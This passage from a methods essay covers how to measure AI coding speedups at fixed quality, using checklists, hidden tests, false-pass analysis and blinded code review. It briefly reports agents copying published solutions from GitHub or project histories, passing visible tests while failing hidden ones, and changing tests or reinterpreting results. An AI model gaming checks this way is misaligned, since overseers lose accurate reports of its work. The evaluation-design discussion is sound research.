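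Quality still matters when the estimated saving is this close to zero. On a two-hour task, a 4% saving is less than five minutes. If developers using AI spent five more minutes on documentation than they would have without it, the true saving at equal quality would be about twice the recorded saving.

One alternative METR lists is a simpler experiment in which the researchers set the tasks. Participants then can't hold back tasks they would hate to do without AI. The researchers can also use a much better completion criterion, because they can write detailed requirements for a dozen tasks of their own but could hardly do so for 800 tasks in 143 strangers' projects.

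### Writing a usable criterion

The reviewers who examined early-2025 agent drafts for METR (2025) used a checklist that makes a good starting point. They looked for five kinds of fault:

- The core function is missing or wrong.
- Major parts of the task lack adequate tests.
- Key documentation is missing or below the project's standard.
- The code fails the project's checks on formatting or types.
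- Something else, such as brittle or unreadable code, would probably prevent a merge.

Each answer was yes or no. A draft counted as complete only if it had none of the faults, so good documentation couldn't make up for a bug.

For a timing study, the researchers should write the checklist for each task before the coin toss that decides whether AI is allowed. Afterwards, the developer and perhaps the researchers know the result, and they may be tempted to interpret a vague requirement such as "adequate tests" generously. A more precise requirement is "a test that interrupts training at step 50 and compares the order of the batches, on one machine and on eight". That test would have caught the difference between the two engineers' versions of the restart fix.

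The checklist also needs an upper limit, which METR's reviewers did not need. It should list the likely extras and exclude them from the task. Some extra work is worth doing on a real project, so banning it entirely would be unrealistic, but participants can do it on a second timer. The main timer then measures the set task and the second measures scope creep, a figure missing from the 2025 trial.

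A specific person has to decide whether the work passes. Ideally, the same person judges a given task in both arms without knowing which arm the work came from. Burckhardt proposed a similar follow-up to METR's trial, in which experts would review pull requests without knowing whether AI was involved. The clock stops when the participant submits and resumes if the judge sends the work back, and the task's time is the total of these periods. To discourage participants from relying on the judge to find bugs, the judge should name the failed item but not explain how to fix it.

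### An example: reproducing a training result

Suppose a paper reports that a new learning rate schedule lets a small language model reach a given level of accuracy in 20% fewer training steps. (The learning rate controls how much the model changes at each step, and the schedule sets how that rate rises and falls during training.) The task is to find out whether this holds on the team's own code and data. A usable criterion might look like this:

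| Item | What the judge checks | Shortcut it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Core result | Three runs of each schedule from new random starting points, with the steps needed in every run | Reporting one lucky run |
| Fair comparison | The same five learning rates tried for the old schedule and the new one | Tuning only the new schedule |
| Data | A script confirms that none of the text used to measure accuracy is in the training data | Assuming that someone else checked |
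| Tests | A test compares the schedule with values worked out by hand at four different steps | Trusting the code because the model improves |
| Documentation | One command rebuilds the results from the raw logs, and a short note lists every departure from the paper | Typing the numbers in by hand |
| Scope limit | One model size, 16 training runs and one table of results, with anything else on the second timer | Polishing on the main timer |
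| Judge | A named researcher who isn't a participant runs the command on a clean machine | Deciding for yourself that it's finished |

Ten of the 16 runs test five learning rates with each schedule, and the other six are for the final comparison. The number of runs is fixed because an agent can easily launch 50 more, and the results in one arm would then rest on more evidence than those in the other.

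The criteria in the table don't require the paper's claim to be true, because a careful experiment that finds no saving has to count as finished. If the criterion were "reproduce the 20% saving", a participant could stop as soon as that number appeared, and someone in a hurry could keep trying random starting points until it did.

Training also involves a lot of waiting. METR's rule of counting only active work is sensible, since an overnight run shouldn't add eight hours to the task. But in the follow-up, some developers found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. It's safer to record both active and elapsed time, and to have participants do one study task at a time.

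Suppose a participant without AI passes the checklist after 240 minutes of active work. A participant with AI submits after 95 minutes but has tuned only the new schedule, so the judge sends the work back. Fixing this takes her another 40 minutes. Along the way, she also spends 20 minutes on attractive plots that the task didn't ask for.

| Rule | Time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the participant is satisfied | 95 min | 2.5x |
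| Stop when the checklist passes | 135 min | 1.8x |
| Stop when the checklist passes, with the plots included | 155 min | 1.5x |

To keep the example simple, the plots come after the first submission. The middle figure is the closest to a fixed-quality speedup.

A checklist this detailed changes the task. Much of the difficulty in research is working out what needs checking, and with the list, both participants already know to tune the old schedule as carefully as the new one. An agent can also follow instructions this explicit, so the study may overstate how much AI helps with vaguer work. Becker and colleagues had a similar concern about the clearly scoped tasks in their trial, although they note that clear tasks may suit human experts as well. It is still better to show everyone the list and report the result as a speedup on well-specified tasks. If the researchers hid the list, the time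 would partly measure how well participants guess what the judge wants.

No list will anticipate every fault, so METR's reviewers kept a category for other problems. For the training result, the judge could also say whether they would base their next experiment on it as it stands. If the answer is no, the judge should give a written reason, so that the researchers can check whether the judge is applying the agreed standard or a new one.

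## Correctness tests as the quality bar

Correctness tests are the obvious way to automate the part of a judge's checklist that covers the code's behavior. They take seconds and apply the same rule to code from both arms, whereas a judge is slow, costs money and may become stricter or more lenient as the study goes on.

### From writing the tests to stopping the clock

The researchers start with a task description and a reference solution, which proves that the task is possible. They or an independent engineer then write tests that the reference solution passes. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the two kinds of tests in SWE-bench, a set of coding problems from real open-source projects that AI companies use to compare their models. Some tests fail on the original code and pass once someone has fixed the problem. Regression tests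 pass on the original code and should still pass after the fix, so they catch a fix that breaks something else.

Like the checklist, the tests have to be ready before the study starts. The researchers also decide whether participants and their AI tools can see the tests. During the study, a server runs all the tests on each submission and logs the time and how many tests passed. The clock stops at the first submission that passes them all.

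### False passes and false fails

A false pass accepts work below the quality bar, and a false fail rejects work that meets it. If the restart job has to work on eight machines, the second engineer's version got a false pass. She stopped at 30 minutes. If the missing part would have taken another 15, the fixed-quality speedup is 60/45, or 1.33x, instead of the recorded 2x.

Tests that fail correct work add time to the task. Suppose both engineers' versions do meet the bar, after 60 minutes without AI and 30 with it, but the test checks for the saved position under the name "data_position", which isn't in the issue. An engineer who called it "next_batch" has a correct program that fails the test, and she may spend 20 minutes looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

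| Who gets the false fail | Time without AI | Time with AI | Observed speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 min | 30 min | 2.0x |
| Only the engineer without AI | 80 min | 30 min | 2.7x |
| Only the engineer with AI | 60 min | 50 min | 1.2x |
| Both, losing 20 minutes each | 80 min | 50 min | 1.6x |
| Both, each taking a third longer | 80 min | 40 min | 2.0x |

Test errors therefore cancel out if they are equally common in both arms and change the times by the same proportion. For an analysis of log times, let f₀ and f₁ be the shares of tasks with a false pass without and with AI, and g₀ and g₁ the shares with a false fail. If a false pass cuts the recorded time to a fraction *c* of what it should have been, and a false fail multiplies it by *d*, then

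bias = (1/*c*)^(f₁ − f₀) × *d*^(g₀ − g₁)

Suppose each false pass leaves half the work undone, and false passes occur in 30% of tasks done with AI and 10% of tasks done without it. This inflates the measured speedup by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so a fixed-quality speedup of 2x would be measured as 2.3x. If the rate were 30% in both arms, there would be no bias, even though almost a third of the finished work would be below standard.

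A false fail can also stop someone from finishing. In the Copilot trial, 35 of the 45 programmers with AI finished, as did 35 of the 50 without it. The average times cover only those who finished, so anyone who gave up because of a faulty test would have been left out of the averages instead of raising them.

### Visible and hidden tests

The Copilot trial used twelve visible tests that the programmers could not change. Peng and colleagues let them submit as often as they liked and see how many tests had passed. This was a reasonable design in 2022, when Copilot suggested code as people typed. An agent in 2026 can run visible tests itself and keep editing until the program passes them, whether or not it would pass tests the agent hasn't seen.

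AI tools may pass visible tests without solving the task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents passed nearly all visible tests but did worse on hidden tests that combined the same features, especially on larger tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't proof of cheating, since an honest attempt can also miss cases. The distinction hardly matters for a timing study, because in both cases the timing stopped before the task was finished.

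Hiding the tests makes it harder to write code just to pass them, but it also makes false fails harder to fix. An engineer who can read the restart test will see that it expects the name "data_position" and rename her variable in a minute, but if the test is hidden, she may never guess the problem. Resubmitting also gradually reveals what the hidden tests check, and an agent can resubmit much faster than a person. A sensible compromise is to give participants a few visible examples, limit how often they can submit to the hidden tests, and keep a final set that the researchers run only once, after the study. The failure rates on that final set show whether one arm had more false passes than the other.

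Keeping the tests hidden also requires precautions. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI blocks network access in its own runs of the benchmark and deletes the project's later history, which contains the human solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. An uplift study can hardly cut participants off from the internet, since people normally work with it, so it should use tasks with no published solution.

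### METR's August 2025 study

The study that supplied the 26-minute repair estimate shows how much work hidden tests can miss. METR drew the 18 issues from its 2025 trial, 15 from stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a library for testing Python programs. It chose issues for which the original developer had written tests, starting with the shortest. People had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to complete each one.

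The agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, worked in a copy of the project from before the human fix and could not see the developer's tests. Its instructions were to test its solution and run the project's formatting checks. In several runs it found the human solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those runs.

On average, 38% of the agent's attempts passed all the developer's tests, with a 95% interval from 19% to 57%. METR manually reviewed one randomly chosen attempt per issue, leaving out three for lack of time. None of the 15 attempts reviewed was mergeable, including the four that had passed the tests.

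| Fault found by the reviewers | 11 drafts that failed the tests | 4 drafts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Inadequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests served their purpose of detecting faults in core function. Every draft that failed had such a fault, compared with one of the four that passed. The tests were little help in detecting other problems. One of the four passes was false if the quality bar is working code, and all four were false if the bar is a mergeable change. Later, maintainers of three projects also rejected many changes that had passed their tests.

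One draft added a function that cuts text into pieces without splitting an emoji in half. There were 26 tests, and METR judged that the agent's function behaved identically to the human-written one. But the agent had ignored an existing helper function, and its tests and documentation weren't good enough. METR estimated that repairs would take 15 minutes.

Another draft added a function that runs a given operation on every element of an array. Unlike the human's version, which returned nothing, the agent's returned the array and skipped any gaps in it. The six tests covered neither difference, and METR's reviewer wasn't sure which behaviour was right. Writing more tests wouldn't settle this, because someone would first have to decide what the function should do.

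### A ceiling of about 3x

The 26 minutes of repairs put a limit on the speedup, because the human versions took only 78 minutes (1.3 hours) on average. If a developer spends *h* minutes getting the draft out of the agent, then

fixed-quality speedup = 78 / (*h* + 26)

Even if the draft takes no human time, the speedup is only 78/26, or 3x. A study that stopped timing when the tests passed would leave out the 26 minutes and could report almost any speedup.

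| Human time spent on the draft | Speedup if the clock stops at passing tests | Speedup to a mergeable change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 min | No limit | 3.0x |
| 10 min | 7.8x | 2.2x |
| 20 min | 3.9x | 1.7x |
| 52 min | 1.5x | 1.0x |

The ceiling is uncertain because it is based on four drafts whose repair times METR's staff estimated without doing the repairs. If the true average repair time were 13 minutes, the ceiling would be 6x, and if it were 52 minutes, the ceiling would be 1.5x. The 78 minutes is also an average over all 18 issues, so if the agent passed the tests mainly on the shorter ones, the ceiling for those is lower. That average comes from a trial that allowed AI on about half of its tasks, so it may include some work done with AI.

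Drafts that failed the tests raised the average repair time to 42 minutes across all 15 drafts. That average would limit the speedup to 1.9x if a developer had to repair every draft, but in practice developers can discard bad ones.

Current agents may leave far less to repair, or do the repairs themselves, but a 10x speedup on a 78-minute task still requires a person to spend at most 7.8 minutes on everything, including instructions, checking and repairs.

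### Tests that reject correct work

Faulty tests are common even in benchmarks that experts have checked. Three software engineers screened each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests and vague descriptions. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of these problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found that 59.4% of the 138 had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to solve.

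The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description didn't mention, so correct solutions without a function of that name failed. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description didn't specify. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

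The audit picked problems that a model often failed, so its 59.4% flaw rate is too high for the benchmark as a whole. But the flawed problems it found make up 16% of all 500, which is already above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5% to 10% error rate.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. According to The Decoder, one task's description specified a single space, but its hidden test required two.

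The 30% includes tasks with misleading descriptions and tests that let incomplete work through, as well as tests that fail correct work. These weak tests were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review.

Both benchmarks took their tests from pull requests, where each test was written to check one specific change. Researchers who borrow tasks from open-source projects for an uplift study will have the same problem, and it may affect the two arms differently. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. On one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the project's release notes. A participant with that model can pass the faulty test, while one without AI can't.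 In the formula above, g₀ is then larger than g₁, and AI looks faster than it is.

Researchers can find many of these faults in a pilot by asking engineers who haven't seen the reference solution to do each task, then examining every solution the tests reject. During the study, a participant who believes a test is wrong should be able to stop the clock and appeal to someone who doesn't know which arm the work came from.

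### Tests that accept wrong work

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured false passes on SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model write plausible but wrong solutions that passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to catch them. The 30 agents they evaluated had 11,041 solutions that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of these (20%) failed the stronger tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

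In one task, a program had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so it did not catch the 25 solutions that would break if the password were stored as a number. Of 100 rejected solutions that Yu and colleagues examined, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed other cases.

Stronger tests can also be too strict. The researchers found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests that depended on details of the reference solution, and they corrected those tests by hand. Excluding the 53 tasks lowers the false-pass rate to 15%. Two earlier studies, summarized in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), found false-pass rates of 12.75% for one agent and 7.8% on average for three others.

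All these rates are for AI agents working alone. Calculating the bias in an uplift study also requires the rate for people without AI on the same tests. If that rate were zero and the rate with AI were 20%, with half the work missing each time, a 2x speedup would again appear as 2.3x. If people without AI miss the same cases just as often, the bias could be close to zero.

### When research code passes and is still wrong

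Research code that passes its tests can still produce a plausible but wrong number. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied this in finite element analysis, which calculates how structures bend and vibrate by dividing them into small pieces. They gave six AI models 17 tasks with detailed specifications and let them run and revise their code. The models submitted 926 programs as finished, and 249 (27%) failed an independent check against known correct results.

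AI judges then read the records of those 249 attempts to work out why the agents' own checks had missed the errors. Several reasons could apply to the same attempt:

| Weakness in the agent's own checks | Share of the 249 failures |
|---|---|
| Tests left out relevant cases | 73.1% |
| Checks were too general to confirm the numbers | 70.3% |
| Tests shared an error with the code | 28.5% |
| Agent changed the test or reinterpreted its result | 12.0% |
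| Agent changed the code after testing it | 6.0% |
| Test allowed too large an error | 4.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol tested one program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was calculating, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to work out the expected answers.

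If a timing study lets participants stop when their own tests pass, and the same AI wrote both the code and the tests, the two can share a misreading of the specification, and incorrect code will pass. People can misread a specification too, but an independent tester is less likely to misread it in the same way.

Hamdi and colleagues had one model, GPT-6 Astra, write the code and another, Claude Fable 5.1, test it without seeing the source. Only 6 of 85 submissions were wrong, compared with 15 of 85 when Astra had to answer in one attempt without running anything. The pair also had more computing power and could run its code, so the separate tester may not account for all of the improvement. The 85 runs cost $65.72, or about 77 cents each, so cost is no reason for a study to leave out a separate tester.

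Researchers should check the tests that an AI writes. Without running any code, Fable wrote correct programs 87.1% of the time, the highest rate among 15 models. But on average only 49.9% of its tests both accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones. Researchers can do the same check by running their study's tests on a few solutions they know to be right or wrong.

### What stronger tests add

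A property-based test checks a rule that should hold for every input by trying many random inputs. *Teralizer* (2025) gives the example of a test that the absolute value of 0 is 0, which passes even if the program gets every positive number wrong. Trying several positive inputs would expose the fault. For the restart job, the rule could be that an interrupted run reads the same batches in the same order as an uninterrupted one. The test would interrupt training at random steps on random numbers of machines, so it would probably catch the version that works on only one machine.

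The evidence on how much property-based tests add is mixed. Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, planted faults in 40 projects and found that each property-based test caught about 50 times as many as the average conventional test. Of the faults the tests found, 76% turned up within the first 20 random inputs, so the extra running time can be small. But in *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), which covered four modules with extensive hand-written tests, property-based tests caught only 3 of 366 planted faults that the hand-written ones had missed. Property-based tests are probably most useful in a new study with few tests, as long as the rule they check is specific enough. Many of the failed finite element programs satisfied general rules, such as symmetry, that a wrong answer can also satisfy.

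For results that depend on data, the researchers can withhold some data from participants and rerun the finished analysis on it. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) describes an evaluation by Luo and colleagues of two systems that automate research. The evaluation found test data leaking into training, unsuitable metrics, and selective choice of benchmarks and results. These faults were easy to miss in the finished papers, and finding them required the logs and code. A rerun on held-out data should expose a score that came from leaked data or a lucky selection, but it won't expose an unsuitable metric, because the rerun uses the same metric. Scoring a saved model again takes little compute, but repeating the learning rate comparison from scratch means doing the training runs twice.

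A machine-checked proof goes further than tests because it covers every input within its stated assumptions. Such proofs used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the total length at 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. A study could reasonably require a proof that the restart code never skips or repeats a batch. What makes a comparison of two learning rate schedules fair would be much harder to specify in a form a computer can check, so a program can be proved to meet its specification and still run the wrong experiment.

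## Code review as the quality bar

A reviewer who knows the project can object that the code runs the wrong experiment, or that it solves the right problem in a way the team will regret. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C++ project. The task was to write a function for printing warnings and to use it wherever the program prints one. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error stream. Users see the same text either way, so a test of the program's current output would not catch the problem. But if someone later changes the function to write to a log file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. The project's maintainer treated this as a reason to reject the change.

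Reviewers mostly add to tests by catching problems like these. On the restart job, a reviewer might ask why the engineer wrote 120 lines when the project already has a function for saving state. The reviewer might also be unable to follow the code, or might know that another team's script reads the save files and will break if their format changes. Tests would catch that breakage only if somebody had thought to write one for it.

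### How review fits into a timed task

A round of review starts when the participant submits a pull request and ends when the reviewer accepts it or asks for changes.

Suppose the engineer submits the restart fix after 80 minutes of work and the reviewer gets to it 16 hours later. He spends 15 minutes on it and finds the crash on old save files. She fixes the crash in 25 minutes and waits another two hours, and he accepts the new version after a five-minute look. She has worked for 105 minutes and he for 20, but about 20 hours have passed. If AI had cut her first draft from 80 minutes to 40, the speedup would be 1.6x in her working time but only 1.03x in elapsed time. The study should pause her clock while she waits, as it would during an overnight training run.

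Even if the clock pauses while a participant spends 16 hours on other things, her measured time still includes remembering how her code works before she can change it. This may take longer if AI wrote the code, since people seem to know such code less well. That extra time is a real effect of working with AI, so the study should count it.

### METR's maintainer study

The best evidence on how review differs from tests comes from METR's March 2026 study. METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark: two from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which builds documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier.

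METR uploaded each change to a private copy of the project as it stood before the original fix. The maintainers knew that humans had written some of the changes, but not which ones. They accepted each change or requested revisions, gave their main reason, and rated how far along the change was. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other reviewers rated their reviews highly, so they had little reason to approve changes carelessly.

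The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% merge rate, for example, gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below their automatic grader scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment.

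Some of the rejected changes had bad style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or failed to solve the problem, despite passing the tests. Maintainers being strict about the last few details explains only part of the gap. The unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8 when METR counted a change as good enough if the maintainer rated it more than 80% finished, a bar that about 85% of the human changes cleared.

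The choice of bar also changes how capable a model looks. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model completes half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it was about 50 minutes when the work was graded by tests and about eight minutes when it was graded by maintainers. METR considers these estimates less stable than its usual ones because the benchmark has few long tasks, but it is confident that grading by tests overstates the figure by a lot.

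The result doesn't establish that half of AI code is unusable. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR says it isn't claiming a fundamental limit on what the models can do, and expects better prompting to fix many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on every pull request, because those checks no longer worked on the old versions of the projects. As a partial substitute, METR told them that the changes had passed a test-based grader. But METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because it hadn't told the agents to write any, and this favoured the AI changes.

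The 68% is uncertain. With 47 changes, the true acceptance rate could easily be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's confidence intervals don't account for this. A raw merge rate of 34% becomes 63% if the true acceptance rate is 54%, and 43% if it is 80%. The rejections of human changes also may not all have been noise. Some of those changes may have had real faults that the original reviewer missed, and standards may have risen since.

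For a timing study, the biggest gap in this evidence is that it doesn't measure how much work a rejected change still needs. That work could be anything from renaming a variable to creating a new design. METR suggests a future study that compares how long AI agents and humans take to finish a change.

### Newer models on a stricter bar

The newest models in METR's study date from the second half of 2025, and later models write much more acceptable code. Lu and colleagues built FrontierCode for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, to measure whether a maintainer would merge an AI's work. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria. In early June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, 13.4%. Claude Fable 5 then scored 29.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

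Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced that benchmark in October with larger tasks and 43% more criteria that a solution must meet to pass. Claude Opus 5.5 led the first results with 45.5%.

A solution scores zero if it fails any essential criterion. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the lesser criteria it also meets. The share of solutions that meet every essential criterion is therefore at least as high as the overall score, so Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% doesn't mean that a maintainer would merge 45.5% of its changes. If the model's passing solutions averaged 85% on the full list, for example, about 54% of its solutions would have passed.

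The bar may also be higher than the one real projects use. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition says its audits often found edge cases that the merged version had missed. Some of the original human changes might therefore fail. METR's 68% is a reason not to compare any such score with 100%. A fair comparison would give human contributors the same short instructions and grade their work by the same criteria.

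Raising the bar also widened Opus 5.5's lead over Gemini 4 Argon, from seven points on the previous version of the benchmark to 19 on the new one. In an uplift study that compares two AI tools, the difference in speed could likewise be small at a low bar and large at a high one.

### What a noisy reviewer does to the clock

When a reviewer turns down acceptable work, the participant has to do another round. Suppose acceptable work passes each round with probability *p*, independently of what happened before. Then

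expected rounds = 1/*p*, and variance = (1 − *p*)/*p*²

At *p* = 0.68, a task takes 1.47 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.83. About one task in ten needs three or more rounds, even though nothing was wrong with those tasks.

This is only an illustration, because METR's maintainers judged old changes once and nobody revised anything. In a real review, the participant knows what the reviewer objected to, so the second round should go better than the first. But a reviewer who dislikes a design will probably still dislike it in the next round, so the rounds aren't independent.

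If each extra round of review takes the participant 15 minutes, an average of 1.47 rounds adds about seven minutes to the average task. Using the same reviewers in both arms doesn't cancel this effect, because the noise adds the same number of minutes to both times, and those minutes are a larger share of the shorter one. The table compares average times for a task that needs 60 minutes without AI and 30 with it.

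| Chance that good work passes a round | Minutes added without AI | Minutes added with AI | Observed speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% in both arms | 0 | 0 | 2.0x |
| 68% in both arms | 7 | 7 | 1.8x |
| 68% without AI, 50% with AI | 7 | 15 | 1.5x |
| 68% without AI, 90% with AI | 7 | 2 | 2.1x |

An even-handed but erratic reviewer makes AI look less useful than it is, and the effect grows as tasks get shorter. A reviewer who is harder on AI-assisted work lowers the measured speedup further, while one who is easier on it raises the measured speedup and probably lets through some work that isn't good enough. Erratic reviewing also makes the times more variable, so the study needs more tasks.

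### Do reviewers treat AI code differently?

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said that when they were still uncertain about a change, they were more likely to withhold approval if AI had written it. They also cared more about reasoning through AI-written changes independently. But their technical reasons for stopping a review, and the kinds of checks they would do, were much the same as for human-written changes. People don't always review the way they say they do, so the survey shows their attitudes but not how those attitudes affect their decisions.

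Some maintainers are openly hostile to AI-generated contributions. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled as "slop", meaning low-value AI output. They found 1,786 in 76 projects, of which maintainers had merged 11. On 117, the only reason a maintainer gave was that the change looked AI-generated. Maintainers gave no reason on another 439, most of them in two projects.

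Some of these judgments were surely right, and Raskin and colleagues looked only at changes that maintainers had already condemned. The contributors were often strangers to the project, while participants in an uplift study are usually colleagues or paid experts. Still, a reviewer who rejects code because it looks AI-generated would ruin the comparison, and so would a project that forbids AI. Maintainers cited violations of an AI policy 141 times. Researchers need to check each project's rules before randomizing tasks there.

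*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) examined 438 changes by AI agents that were meant to reorganize code without altering its behaviour. Projects merged 322 of them, or 73.5%. Of the merged changes, 129 introduced new warnings from a code checker and 27 introduced new warnings from a security scanner. Most of the warnings were about minor things such as long lines, and many of the changes also removed older warnings. The study had no human-written changes for comparison, so it isn't evidence that reviewers favour AI-written code, but it does show that a merge doesn't guarantee any particular standard.

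Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests in their GitHub data got no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. Human-written changes in the same projects were more likely to be reviewed by humans alone. If an uplift study relied on whatever review each project happened to provide, it could unintentionally hold its two arms to different quality bars.

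A change can also fail to merge for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) read 326 bug fixes by AI agents that projects had closed without merging. In 22.1% of cases another pull request had already solved the problem, and in 9.2% the project's software had automatically closed the change after a long period of inactivity. Failed tests, wrong or incomplete fixes, and build or deployment failures together explain only 39%. Treating every unmerged task as unfinished work will therefore misclassify many of them. Researchers should commission their own reviews and ask reviewers only whether the change meets the agreed standard.

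### Blinding the reviewers

A reviewer who doesn't know which arm a change came from can't deliberately favour one. METR withheld the source of each change and removed stray debugging files that would have revealed which changes came from agents. It doesn't claim this fully worked. AI code has recognizable patterns, and a maintainer may remember a human change merged years ago.

Blinding reviewers is easier in an uplift study because a person submits the work in both arms. The researchers can run the same automatic formatter on every change, strip out signatures that AI tools leave in commits, and have participants fill in a short template, since long, tidy free-form descriptions are an obvious clue. Blinding is harder to maintain over several rounds of review, because a participant who answers 12 comments in four minutes is probably using AI. The researchers can hold every resubmission for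 a fixed period before passing it on. They should also ask reviewers to guess the arm after each decision. If the guesses are right about half the time in a study with equal arms, the blinding worked. If they are right 80% of the time, the researchers can at least check whether reviewers were harsher when they guessed AI.

Blinding reviewers makes a study less realistic. The practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* wanted to know where code came from and who would be responsible for it, and a real team would use that information. If a team in practice spends an extra ten minutes on every AI-assisted change, a blinded study won't count that time. Blinded review is the right choice for comparing speed at equal quality, but its timings can't be used to predict how long a wary team will take.

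### Sharing out the reviewers

Two honest reviewers can also have different standards. In METR's study, the adjusted gap between the test pass rate and the maintainer approval rate was 18.3 percentage points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Since pytest and Sphinx each had only one maintainer, it's impossible to tell whether their gaps reflect a strict reviewer, a strict project or weak tests.

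If a stricter reviewer gets more of the AI-assisted work, AI will look slower than it is. Random assignment prevents this on average, and METR used it for scikit-learn, where it had two maintainers. With few reviewers, it is better to give each one the same number of tasks from each arm.

Reviewers' standards also drift over time, because they get tired or stop forgiving a fault they have seen ten times. METR checked whether maintainers became harsher or more lenient over successive batches of changes and found no sign of either. But the estimate was imprecise, and is consistent with the acceptance rate falling by about six points per batch or rising by about nine. Drift matters most if people with AI finish sooner, because their work then reaches the reviewer first. Shuffling the queue within each week removes most of the problem, but some work then waits longer for review.

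### Writing the standard down

A rubric is a list of criteria that the reviewer applies to every change. FrontierCode is a useful model because its rubrics are unusually careful. They separate blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, from criteria such as style that only affect the score. A timing study should count a task as finished once the change passes every blocker, since otherwise one reviewer will hold up a change for something another would let pass with a comment.

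Several of Lu and colleagues' criteria are mechanical. They check the submitted tests by running them on the original, faulty code, where the tests should fail. They also limit which files a change may touch and how many lines it may add. These limits would catch some of the scope creep that researchers could only guess at in the 2025 trial.

The task's author then tests the rubric, first by acting as a lazy programmer and trying to get a bad solution to pass, which exposes false passes. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, which exposes false fails, and four solutions of different quality to check that the scores rank them correctly. Maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. An uplift study with a dozen tasks could use a lighter version, perhaps with one bad solution and one unusual but valid solution per task.

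A rubric makes reviewers more consistent but doesn't ensure that their standard is correct. The two ways of printing a warning behave identically, and another C++ maintainer might have accepted either, so a rubric that requires one of them applies one person's preference to everyone. This does little harm to the comparison between arms as long as participants in both know the rule. If they don't, the arm whose tool happens to produce the maintainer's preferred style will look faster.

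### Control changes

The 47 human changes in METR's study worked as controls because METR knew the projects had accepted them. An uplift study can slip a few such changes into each reviewer's queue at regular intervals. If a reviewer accepts 80% of them in the first month and 50% in the third, the reviewer's standard has become stricter.

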